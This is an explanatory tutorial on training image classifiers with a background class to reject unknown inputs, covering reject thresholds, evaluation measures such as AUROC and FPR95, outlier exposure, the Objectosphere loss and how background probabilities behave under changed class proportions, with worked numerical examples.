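# Training a background class to reject unknown inputs

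## Unknown inputs and how rejection is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. A digit reader, for example, takes a small image of a handwritten character and returns a label from 0 to 9. Its developers train it on thousands of labelled digits and then count how often it labels new digits correctly. That count leaves out the letters, smudges and stray marks that a real scanner also picks up. If the digit reader is given a handwritten "B", it returns a digit, quite possibly 8, because it can only answer with digits. The same thing can happen where mistakes do more harm. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diagnostic tool for five skin conditions, which may label a sixth condition as one of the five.

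Open-set recognition is the task of labeling inputs that belong to the listed classes and rejecting the rest as unknown. Some systems do this with an extra "background" class trained on examples from outside those classes.

### From an image to a set of probabilities

Most image classifiers are neural networks, which process an input in layers. Just before the last layer, the network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, its feature vector. The last layer multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up, once for each class. The result is one raw score per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. With K classes and logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

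$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

A digit classifier with only three classes, 0, 1 and 7, might give an image the logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by that total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the image contains, because the denominator is the sum of the numerators.

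Now suppose that a letter produces logits of −8, −9 and −10. All three are very low, which could indicate that the image resembles none of the three digits. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Each exponential has shrunk by the same factor as the total, so the probabilities are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Even three equal logits give each class a probability of one third, which means "0, 1 or 7, equally likely" rather than "none of these". *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) concludes that a system that needs to leave inputs unassigned must either include an explicit reject option in its training objective or give up the normalisation.

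### Rejecting when the top probability is low

A simpler remedy leaves the network unchanged and accepts its label only when the highest of the K probabilities reaches a threshold, say 0.9. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed this as a baseline for image, text and speech classifiers, and it is still used as one. van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, measure every other method against it.

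The idea of rejecting doubtful inputs is much older and came from work on reading printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) looked for the lowest error rate a recognition system could reach at a given rejection rate, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) returned to the trade-off between the two. Chow's rule rejects an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. If the top class has probability p, choosing it is wrong with probability 1 − p. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of β, accepting the label has an expected loss of 1 − p, so rejection is better whenever p is below 1 − β. For example, if passing a character to a human clerk is a tenth as bad as misreading it, β is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9.

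Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are exactly right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) showed that a single threshold can miss the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A more important assumption here is that all the classes are known in advance. *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) points out that Chow made this assumption, under which the only reason to reject an input is doubt about which class it belongs to.

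A sloppy character halfway between a 4 and a 9 is certainly a digit, but the reader cannot tell which. The letter "B" is not a digit at all. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls refusing the sloppy digit ambiguity rejection and refusing the letter novelty rejection. The paper attributes ambiguity to classes that overlap or a model too simple to separate them, and notes that more training data may not fix either problem. It attributes novelty to a lack of similar examples in the training data. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity, and using it against novelty assumes that unknown inputs will look ambiguous too.

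### Why an unknown input need not look ambiguous

Ordinary training does not guarantee that assumption. The network learns to tell the digits apart, but it never has to learn to tell an 8 from a "B". A "B" has two closed loops, one above the other, which are most of what distinguishes an 8 from the other nine digits, so the logit for 8 can be much higher than the others.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the problem gets worse with distance for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions and every logit is a linear function of the input within each region. If an input is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually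 stays inside one region, and the gap between the highest logit and the next one then grows linearly with α. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a top probability of 0.73 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Under a mild condition on the weights, the top probability approaches 1 in almost every direction, so any threshold below 1 will fail to reject these inputs once α is large enough.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot move outward forever, and Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images. The evidence for images is experimental. In 2016 Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on other kinds of images. Its top probability averaged 91% on random noise and 92% on letters from printed typefaces, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted many of these inputs.

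Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the top probability tended to be lower for unknown inputs than for real digits, even when both were high. Separating the two with a threshold depends on how the scores rank, not on their absolute values, so a strict enough threshold can reject many unknowns. The number rejected depends a good deal on what the unknowns are.

### Known classes, negatives and unseen classes

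*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) sorts all the inputs a classifier might receive into three groups. One of its experiments uses a digit reader.

- The **known classes** are the K classes that the classifier should recognise, here the ten digits.
- The **negatives** are examples of other things that the developers have at hand for training. Dhamija and colleagues used handwritten Latin letters. The literature calls such classes "known unknowns".
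- The **unseen classes** are all the rest, which training never includes and which turn up only in use. For these the experiment used characters from Devanagari, the script of Hindi. The literature calls them "unknown unknowns".

A digit classifier can encounter an unlimited range of unseen classes, so any collection of negatives is a small sample of what is not a digit. A developer who trains with letters as negatives hopes the network will also learn to reject Devanagari characters, coffee stains and other unfamiliar inputs. Testing this requires classes that were absent from training, such as Devanagari characters, because the network has already trained on the letter classes, even if the individual test examples are new. Good results on Devanagari may not hold for other unseen inputs.

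### Three measures, worked through on ten inputs

Every method discussed so far gives an input a label from the known classes and a score that should be higher for known inputs than for unknown ones. The system accepts the label if the score reaches a threshold θ. Researchers evaluate the results with several measures, three of which are common.

**AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, with half credit for ties. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold or on whether the predicted label is right.

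**FPR95** is the share of unknown inputs that the system accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of the known ones. Lower is better. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some authors treat the known inputs as the "positive" class and others the unknown ones. In the second usage, FPR95 is the share of known inputs rejected when the system rejects 95% of the unknown ones, so FPR95 values from different papers may not be comparable.

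The **correct classification rate**, or CCR, is the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and labels correctly. Dhamija and colleagues report it at a chosen false positive rate (FPR), meaning the share of unknown inputs accepted:

$$\text{CCR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{known inputs with the right label and a score of at least } \theta}{\text{all known inputs}}$$

$$\text{FPR}(\theta) = \frac{\text{unknown inputs with a score of at least } \theta}{\text{all unknown inputs}}$$

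Here are ten invented inputs to a digit reader, five digits and five letters, in order of their top probability.

| Input | Label returned | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| digit 7 | 7 | 0.99 |
| letter O | 0 | 0.98 |
| digit 3 | 3 | 0.97 |
| digit 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| digit 4 | 9 (wrong) | 0.90 |
| letter B | 8 | 0.80 |
| digit 5 | 5 | 0.70 |
| letter S | 5 | 0.60 |
| letter A | 4 | 0.50 |
| letter T | 7 | 0.40 |

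AUROC is the fraction of digit-letter pairs in which the digit scores higher. Here there are 25 pairs. The 7 outscores all five letters, the 3, the 1 and the 4 each outscore four, and the 5 outscores three. The digit therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.80. The misread 4 counts as much as any other digit.

For FPR95, the threshold must accept at least 95% of the digits. With five digits, that means all of them, since four would be only 80%. The threshold has to drop to 0.70 to accept the 5, and at that level it also accepts the letters O and B. Two of the five letters are accepted, so the FPR95 is 40%.

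The correct classification rate depends on how many letters the system is allowed to accept. If it may accept one in five, the threshold can be 0.90. The system then accepts four digits and labels three of them correctly, so the rate is 60%. If it may accept no letters, the threshold has to be higher than the O's score of 0.98. The system then accepts only the 7, and the rate drops to 20%. Excluding that one high-scoring letter also excludes two digits that the system had labeled correctly.

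### Good averages and strict limits

With more inputs, the gap between AUROC and performance under a strict limit on false acceptances can become extreme. If ten of 1,000 letters score above all 1,000 digits and the other 990 score below them all, each digit outscores 990 letters, so the AUROC is 0.99. FPR95 is also excellent, at 1%. But if the application can tolerate only one false acceptance per 1,000 letters, the threshold must exclude at least nine of the ten top letters. That puts it above every digit, so the correct classification rate is zero.

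AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as the threshold falls. The part of the curve where the system accepts fewer than 1% of unknowns spans a hundredth of the plot's width, so accepting no known inputs there lowers AUROC by at most 0.01. In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) object to such area measures because they combine all thresholds, while a working system uses only one.

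Real networks show the same pattern. In a 2018 experiment by Dhamija and colleagues, an ordinary digit network with a threshold on its top probability had a correct classification rate of 90% when it was allowed to accept one Devanagari character in ten. The rate fell to 8% at one in 100 and to zero at one in 1,000. In 2025, Rabinowitz and colleagues reported a similarly steep decline for top-probability thresholding with a much larger network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes of photographs.

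Rejection can also fail at less strict limits. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested a refined form of top-probability thresholding on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its AUROC against photographs of house numbers was 0.90, but the threshold that accepted 95% of the known images also accepted 51% of the house numbers. The same threshold accepted only 4% of the images from a different collection, which showed everyday objects.

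The sensible limit depends on the use. If a million stray marks pass through a scanner each day, falsely accepting 1% of them produces 10,000 false digits daily. Strict limits are routine in biometrics, where an accepted unknown may be an impostor. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) describes false positive rates of 1% and 0.1% as standard operating points for vein recognition.

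The threshold used for FPR95 depends only on known inputs, so a developer can fix it in advance. A threshold meant to accept 1% of unknowns requires examples of unknowns, and before deployment the only ones available are negatives. If unseen classes later score higher than those negatives, more than 1% of their inputs will be accepted. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend setting one threshold on the known data, or on a separate set of unknowns, and using it for every collection in the final test.

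## How a classifier is trained with a background class

A background class trains a classifier to reject unknown inputs. For a digit classifier, the developers add an output to the network and train it with letters, smudges and other non-digits, for which the new output is the correct answer. An ordinary classifier can reject inputs that score below a threshold, but this works only if unknown inputs score lower than known ones, which ordinary training does not ensure.

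### The training procedure

The developers start with their labelled digits, in K = 10 classes, and collect negatives such as handwritten letters. They give every negative the same label, K + 1, whether it is an "A", a "T" or a stray line. In a data file, this label can simply be the word "background" in the label column, as in the example in *Open-Set Recognition*, a guide to the machine-learning software package Ludwig.

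Next they add one output to the last layer. If the feature vector has 512 numbers, the new output brings 512 more weights and usually one constant. Softmax now covers K + 1 logits:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K} + e^{z_{K+1}}}$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −log of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

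For example, a small classifier might have three outputs, one for the digit 8, one for the digit 3 and one for background. Partway through training, a letter "B" produces logits of 2.0 for 8, 0.5 for 3 and 1.8 for background, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.49, 0.11 and 0.40. The correct answer is background, so the loss is −log 0.40, or 0.91. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is that output's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct output and 0 for the others, so the slopes are 0.49, 0.11 and −0.60. Gradient descent moves each logit against its slope, so this example lowers the logit for 8, slightly lowers the logit for 3 and raises the logit for background.

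The same correction also passes back through the earlier layers and changes the feature vectors. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) note in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* that methods which only process a finished network's outputs lack this advantage. Such methods cannot separate known and unknown inputs whose feature vectors already overlap.

### Weighting the classes

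Developers often have far more negatives than examples of any one known class. Bisgin and colleagues compensate by weighting each example's loss according to the size of its class:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_{y_n} \log p_{n,y_n}, \qquad w_c = \frac{N}{C \cdot N_c}$$

Here N is the number of training examples, N_c the number in class c, C the number of outputs (K + 1 with a background class), and y_n the label of example n.

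Suppose the digit reader has 1,000 examples of each digit and 40,000 negatives. Then N is 50,000 and C is 11. Each digit class gets a weight of 50,000 / (11 × 1,000), or about 4.55, and the background class gets 50,000 / (11 × 40,000), or about 0.114. Each digit example now counts 40 times as much as each negative, and all 11 classes have the same total weight.

Negatives make up 80% of the training examples, so without the weights, most corrections early in training push the network toward answering "background" to everything. It can still learn to recognize digits that look unlike most letters, such as a clear 7. Its performance on digits suffers most where digits and letters look alike. Suppose a two-looped shape appears in the training data as one 8 and ten B's. An unweighted network that fits these examples gives background a probability of 10/11, or 0.91, and is likely to reject any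 real 8 written that way. With the weights, the one 8 counts 4.55 and the ten B's together count 1.14, so the network gives 8 a probability of 0.80 and accepts the B's as 8s too. Whether rejecting real 8s or accepting B's is worse depends on the application. The weights also change what the background output estimates.

### Three decision rules

After training, the developers need a rule for turning the K + 1 probabilities into a label or a rejection. The simplest rule picks the most probable class and rejects the input if that class is background. Another rejects the input whenever the background probability reaches a threshold. A third uses only the probabilities of the known classes and accepts the input only if the largest of them reaches a threshold.

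These rules can disagree. Suppose the trained reader gives a new "B" the same logits as before, 2.0, 0.5 and 1.8, and gives a badly written digit that looks like something between an 8 and a 3 the logits 2.0, 1.9 and −3.0. The thresholds below, 0.3 and 0.6, are only examples.

| Input | Probabilities (8, 3, background) | Largest output wins | Reject if background is at least 0.3 | Accept if largest known is at least 0.6 |
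|---|---|---|---|---|
| letter B | 0.49, 0.11, 0.40 | accepts as 8 | rejects | rejects |
| unclear digit | 0.52, 0.47, 0.004 | accepts as 8 | accepts as 8 | rejects |

The background output still affects the third rule because it takes a share of the total probability. If softmax used only the two digit logits for the "B", it would give 8 a probability of 0.82, enough to pass the threshold of 0.6. Including the background logit lowers that probability to 0.49.

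Bisgin and colleagues use the third rule. They argue that a high background probability forces every known probability down, while a low one does not mean that any known class is likely, as the unclear digit shows. They conclude that the background probability adds no new information, but this is too strong if the reason for rejection matters. The "B" and the unclear digit have nearly the same top digit probability but different background probabilities. A post office that sends unclear digits to a clerk but discards images of letters such as "B" would need both the top digit probability and the background probability.

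Choosing the class with the largest output leaves no threshold to adjust, so the developers cannot trade false acceptances against false rejections. Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, add a constant to the background logit before comparing the outputs. They choose the constant so that the system accepts 95% of a separate set of known examples, which requires no examples of unknowns. With a constant of 0.3, the background logit of the "B" rises from 1.8 to 2.1, which exceeds the 2.0 for 8, so the reader rejects the "B".

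### Origins in character reading and speech

Linden and Kindermann used a garbage class for neural networks in 1989. A year later, Matan, Kiang and colleagues (1990), in *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures*, used a simpler device that needs no negatives. As Dhamija and colleagues describe it, the network has an extra output whose logit is a fixed number α, which training never changes. It stands for "none of the above", and the probability of a known class becomes

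$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{\alpha} + e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Setting the logit of the "none of the above" output to a constant α gives softmax a fixed level to compare the other logits with. Without it, logits of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. With α set to 0, the top class in the first set gets a probability of only 0.0003, and almost all the rest goes to "none of the above". The top class in the second set gets 0.61, and "none of the above" gets 0.08. Training also pushes the correct logit well above α, because the loss stays high otherwise.

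Training includes no letters, so the network isn't taught to give them low logits. A "B" that strongly activates the output for 8 is still accepted as an 8. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) describes a loss for digit recognition with a similar fixed constant, which represents a background class of "rubbish".

The alternative was to train on actual non-digits, as Bromley and Denker (1993) did for digit readers in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*. A trained background output replaces the constant α with a logit that the network computes for each input, so the logit can be high for a "B" and low for an 8.

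Speech researchers had a similar problem, because a system that detects a few keywords in a conversation has to ignore everything else people say. In 1994, Chang and Lippmann's *Figure of Merit Training for Detection and Spotting* described training on target and background classes as a common way to build such detectors. Their system detected 20 keywords in telephone conversations about credit cards and had one "filler" model for other speech. It subtracted the filler's log score from the keyword's and reported the keyword if the difference passed a threshold. A classifier with a background class can do the equivalent by subtracting the background logit from the largest known-class logit and applying a threshold, which gives the same decisions as adding an adjustable constant to the background logit.

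Chang and Lippmann also found that ordinary training, which fits the probabilities for every input, can use much of the network's capacity on common background sounds that are easy to distinguish from keywords. The difficult cases are near misses. For example, the high-scoring false alarms they show for "card" are all instances of "car". They changed the training so that each example counted according to its effect on the detection rate, averaged over false-alarm rates of 1 to 10 per keyword per hour. On speakers kept out of training, that average detection rate rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Class weights do not solve this problem because they give every negative the same weight, however similar it is to the keyword.

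Later speech systems continued to use background classes. *Multi-task learning and weighted cross-entropy for DNN-based keyword spotting* describes a detector for the word "Alexa" with separate background outputs for speech and for other sounds.

### How object detectors get their negatives

The background class became a standard component through its use in object detectors, which find and name the objects in a photograph. Many detectors first propose a large number of image regions that might contain an object, then classify each one. Most of these regions show only sky, road or wall, so the classifier needs a class for regions that contain nothing of interest.

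The negatives come from the training photographs and require no extra annotation. Annotators have already drawn boxes around the objects on their list, and a region without a labelled object becomes a background example. This provides many negatives from the kinds of scenes in which the detector will be used.

However, a region without a *labelled* object may still contain an object. If the annotators mark cars and people but not zebras, the detector is trained to treat a zebra as background. A benchmark that uses the same labels then counts ignoring the zebra as correct. Dhamija and colleagues point out that in PASCAL and MS-COCO, two widely used sets of annotated photographs, the training negatives are representative of the test negatives by construction. This may not be true outside such collections. In 2018 they knew of no formal test of background classes on classes absent from training.

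*Few-shot Open-set Recognition Using Background as Unknowns* (Song, Zhang and Lin, 2022) uses image backgrounds as negatives, as detectors do, for classifiers with only a few training images per class. The method finds the parts of an image that contribute most to its class score, suppresses them, and repeats the search to catch parts it missed. It then uses what remains, such as the branch behind a bird, as a negative.

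### One region for everything else

Dhamija and colleagues object that a single background class requires the features of all unknown inputs to lie in one region of feature space, however similar an input may be to a known class. The reason lies in the last layer. Leaving out constants, the logit of class k is the product of a weight vector w_k and the feature vector φ. Background wins when

$$(w_{K+1} - w_k) \cdot \varphi > 0 \quad \text{for every known class } k$$

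Each of these K conditions divides feature space with a flat boundary and keeps one side. The region that satisfies all of them is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. The network has to map a "B", a coffee stain and a Devanagari character into this one region, even though they have little in common and the "B" shares most of its strokes with an 8.

The task is still possible. The region can be very large, so the "B" and the stain need not have similar feature vectors, and the earlier layers are flexible enough to bring dissimilar images together. Known classes have the same restriction, since a dog class has to include both poodles and greyhounds. But dogs share features that a network can learn, while the members of the background class may have nothing in common except that they are not digits. The network may therefore learn features specific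 to its negatives, such as the strokes of Latin letters, which may be little help in rejecting a coffee stain.

### Several background outputs

One response is to give the background class several regions. PROSER, the method of Zhou and colleagues, starts with a trained K-class network and adds M background outputs, each with its own weight vector v_m. The largest of them becomes the background logit:

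$$z_{K+1} = \max_{1 \le m \le M} v_m \cdot \varphi$$

An input now counts as background if any of the M background outputs scores higher than every known class. Each output has its own convex region, and together the regions can have almost any shape. One output might respond to letter-like strokes and another to blots. Zhou and colleagues describe the result as several scattered clusters instead of one united group.

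PROSER also uses the known examples to train the background outputs. For an image x with correct label y, the loss is

$$L(x) = -\log p_y - \beta \log \tilde{p}_{K+1}$$

where p̃ is the probability of background after removing class y from the comparison, and β sets the importance of the second term. Say an image of an 8 gives logits of 5.0 for 8, 1.0 for 3 and 0.5 for background. With the 8 removed, background has a probability of 0.38 against 0.62 for the 3, so training raises the background logit relative to the 3. The aim is for background to come second on every known image. On a letter, where every digit is wrong, background should then come first.

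That last step is an extrapolation, because training the background class to score higher than the 3 class on images of an 8 does not guarantee that it will score higher than both classes on a "B". PROSER therefore also trains on artificial negatives, which it makes by mixing the internal features of images from different classes.

Because of the maximum, each example corrects only the largest background output. An output that starts out largest on most negatives may therefore stay largest on them while the others learn little, so adding outputs does not ensure more clusters. In a test with 15 known classes of photographs, Zhou and colleagues got better results with several background outputs than with one. Bisgin and colleagues tried between 1 and 100 outputs in nine combinations of dataset and base network, and the best number ranged from 1 to 100 with no clear pattern.

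Song and colleagues also use several background outputs. They label each negative with the background output its features already resemble most, then train with ordinary cross-entropy.

### Equal probabilities instead of an extra class

Outlier exposure removes the extra output altogether. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keep the K known outputs and train the network to give each of them a probability of 1/K on negatives. For classifiers, their objective is

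$$L = \underset{\text{known}}{\text{mean}}\left[-\log p_y\right] + \lambda \; \underset{\text{negatives}}{\text{mean}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k\right]$$

If the network has outputs only for 8 and 3, it gives the "B" from earlier probabilities of 0.82 for 8 and 0.18 for 3. The loss is 0.95, and its minimum is 0.69, when both probabilities are 0.5. Training lowers the logit for 8 and raises the logit for 3 until they are equal. In use, the network rejects an input if its top probability is below a threshold, as an ordinary classifier does.

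Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. These values had a negligible effect on accuracy for the known classes. They mostly fine-tuned networks already trained on the known classes, but found that including the negatives from the start can work even better.

The entropic open-set loss, which Dhamija and colleagues also published in 2018, is nearly identical. It applies the same two terms to known examples and negatives, without λ:

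$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y & \text{if } x \text{ is a known example with label } y \\ -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k & \text{if } x \text{ is a negative} \end{cases}$$

In practice, the methods differ mainly in how much weight they give the negatives. Outlier exposure averages the loss over each group separately, so with λ at 0.5 the negatives have one third of the total weight however many there are. The entropic loss weights every example equally, so the negatives would have 80% of the weight in the earlier example of 10,000 digits and 40,000 negatives. A background class trained with class weights would have one eleventh. Bisgin and colleagues weight the classes when they train a background class but not when they use the entropic loss, so their comparisons of the two methods also reflect this difference in weighting.

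Ludwig's documentation gives the negative term of its entropic loss as the sum of p_k log p_k, which is minus the entropy of the output. Like the formula of Dhamija and colleagues, this is lowest when the probabilities are equal, but it would give almost no correction to the most confident mistakes. If a negative has logits of 10, 0 and 0, the slope of the loss with respect to the top logit is 0.67 under the formula of Dhamija and colleagues and about 0.0009 under the entropy formula.

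Outlier exposure and the entropic loss allow a negative to have any feature vector that gives every known class the same logit, rather than giving negatives a region of their own. With ten digits and 512 features, this condition is nine equations in 512 unknowns, so the feature vectors of a "B" and a coffee stain can still be very different. The "B" can even keep features it shares with an 8, provided that other features cancel their effect on the logits.

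### Shrinking the features of negatives

Such a balance can be fragile. The gap between two logits is the dot product of the feature vector and the difference between the two weight vectors, so it grows with the length of the feature vector. Suppose the weight difference has length 1 and an input's feature vector points 5 degrees away from an exact tie. If the feature vector has length 50, the gap is 4.4 and the top probability, with two classes, is 0.99. If it has length 2, the gap is 0.17 and the top probability is 0.54. Small errors in direction therefore change the probabilities less when the feature vector is short.

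Dhamija and colleagues noticed that ordinary networks already tend this way. In their digit network, the feature vectors of digits had an average length of 95, and those of Devanagari characters 32. Their Objectosphere loss strengthens the tendency by adding a term for length to the entropic loss:

$$J_R(x) = J_E(x) + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert\varphi\rVert,\, 0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a known example} \\ \lVert\varphi\rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a negative} \end{cases}$$

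where ‖φ‖ is the length of the feature vector and ξ is the minimum length wanted for known examples. With ξ at 10, a digit of length 6 has a penalty of 16 and a digit of length 12 has none, while a letter of length 3 has a penalty of 9, all multiplied by λ. The developers can then threshold the top probability multiplied by the feature length. A digit with a probability of 0.9 and a length of 12 scores 10.8, and a letter with the same probability but a length of 2 scores 1.8.

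If the last layer has no constants, a feature vector of zeros makes every logit zero and every probability equal. Dhamija and colleagues prove that this vector is the only minimum of the Objectosphere loss for a negative. The entropic loss also has minima with long feature vectors, but in practice it greatly shortened them. The average length for Devanagari characters was 1.5 with the entropic loss and 2.2 with Objectosphere.

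The ideal Objectosphere network sends every negative to a single point, zero, which is stricter than what a background class requires and so an odd answer to the complaint about a single region. The argument for it is that this point requires no features of its own. A "B" reaches the background region only by activating features that favour background, which the network has to learn from its negatives. It can reach zero just by activating the digit features weakly, and a network that has learned to respond only to digits might also respond weakly to an unfamiliar blot. In practice, negatives stop short of zero, and Dhamija and colleagues allow them to share features with known classes as long as the response is small.

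The drawback is that this adds two more settings, λ and ξ. Raising ξ tends to lengthen all the feature vectors, including those of unknown inputs, so a larger value does not necessarily separate the groups better. Dhamija and colleagues suggest choosing both settings by training on half of the negative classes and testing on the other half.

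## What the background output estimates

Suppose a digit reader gives an image a background probability of 0.2. If training worked ideally, 20% of the training images that look like this one were negatives and 80% were digits. This probability therefore depends on which negatives the developers collected and how many they used. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues derived this result in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). They also worked out what outlier exposure estimates instead and compared the methods on photographs.

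### The ideal output

Write i for the known data and o for the negatives. Their shares of the training mix are p(i) and p(o), which sum to 1. The density p(x|i) describes how common images like x are among the known examples, and p(x|o) does the same for the negatives. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a training image x belongs to the known data:

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid i)\,p(i)}{p(x \mid i)\,p(i) + p(x \mid o)\,p(o)}$$

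Suppose a shape with two loops has a density of 0.02 among the digits and 0.005 among the negatives, and the two groups are the same size. Then p(i|x) is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025), or 0.80.

Cross-entropy training favours exactly this value. Imagine 100 training images so alike that the network has to give them all the same output, 80 of them digits and 20 negatives. If the background probability is b, the average loss from separating digits from background is −0.8 log(1 − b) − 0.2 log b. This is 0.545 when b is 0.1, 0.500 when b is 0.2 and 0.526 when b is 0.3, and setting the slope to zero puts the minimum at exactly 0.2. The same argument applies to all K + 1 outputs, since the loss is lowest when each output equals the share of its label among images like x. The ideal probabilities are therefore

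$$p_{K+1} = 1 - p(i \mid x), \qquad p_k = p(i \mid x)\; p(k \mid x, i) \quad \text{for each known class } k$$

where p(k|x,i) is the probability of class k if x is known to be a digit.

A real network only approximates this. The derivation assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent the ideal function. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that convergence to the ideal function can be infinitely slow.

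### A ratio of two densities

Let r be the density ratio p(x|i) / p(x|o), and let λ be the ratio of the shares, p(o) / p(i). The formula then becomes p(i|x) = r / (r + λ), which rises with r for any λ. Ranking inputs by background probability is therefore equivalent to ranking them by r. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on this ranking.

This ranking is the best possible if the unknown inputs met in use have the same distribution as the negatives. In that case, for any given share of unknown inputs accepted, a threshold on r accepts the largest possible share of known ones. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies to this problem. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same ratio to judge each pixel of an image, with a collection of negatives in place of the real unknowns.

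Ranking inputs by the ratio r can give a very different order from ranking them by the density of the known data alone. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio r is then e^(2−2x). At x = 2, the known density is 0.054 and r is 0.14. At x = −3, the known density is only 0.004, but r is about 2,980 because unknown inputs are much rarer still there.

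A detector that rejects inputs with a low known density would reject −3 before 2. An ideal background class would reject 2 before −3, which is the correct order for these two curves. But it would also accept −3 if the input came from a third source, because r compares the known data only with the negatives used in training.

### When the proportions change

The shares p(i) and p(o) describe the training mix, and an office scanner may receive a quite different mix. For the shape with two loops, r is 4. If 90% of the scanner's inputs are digits, the odds that this shape is a digit are 4 × 9 to 1, a probability of 0.97. If only 10% are digits, the odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. The network outputs 0.80 in both cases because the image is the same.

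The developers can correct the output if they know the new proportions. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, give the standard formula, which multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one and then rescales the results to sum to 1:

$$p_{\text{use}}(y \mid x) = \frac{c_y \; p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x)}{\sum_{j} c_j \; p_{\text{train}}(j \mid x)}, \qquad c_y = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(y)}{p_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

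For the scanner with 90% digits, the factors are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for every digit and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for background. Multiplying by these factors changes the digits' total from 0.80 to 1.44 and the background's from 0.20 to 0.04, so the corrected probability that the input is a digit is 1.44/1.48, or about 0.97.

Weighting the classes in the loss has the same effect as changing the mix. In the earlier example of 10,000 digits and 40,000 negatives, p(i) is 0.2 and the ideal output for our shape is 0.50. The class weights raise the effective p(i) to 10/11 and the output to 0.98. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, tested this on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of them labelled as showing pneumonia. They trained networks with several different weights on the pneumonia class. When pneumonia has a weight of 0.99 and the other class 0.01,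 a score of 0.5 should correspond to a true probability of 1%. After they undid the weighting with a similar formula, the scores closely matched the actual pneumonia rates. However, they averaged many networks for each image, which reduces the overconfidence common in single networks.

A threshold chosen in training can fail for the same reason. Suppose the developers accept an image as a digit whenever p(i|x) is at least 0.80, so that even images right at the threshold are digits four times out of five. At the scanner with 10% digits, fewer than a third of the images at the threshold are digits.

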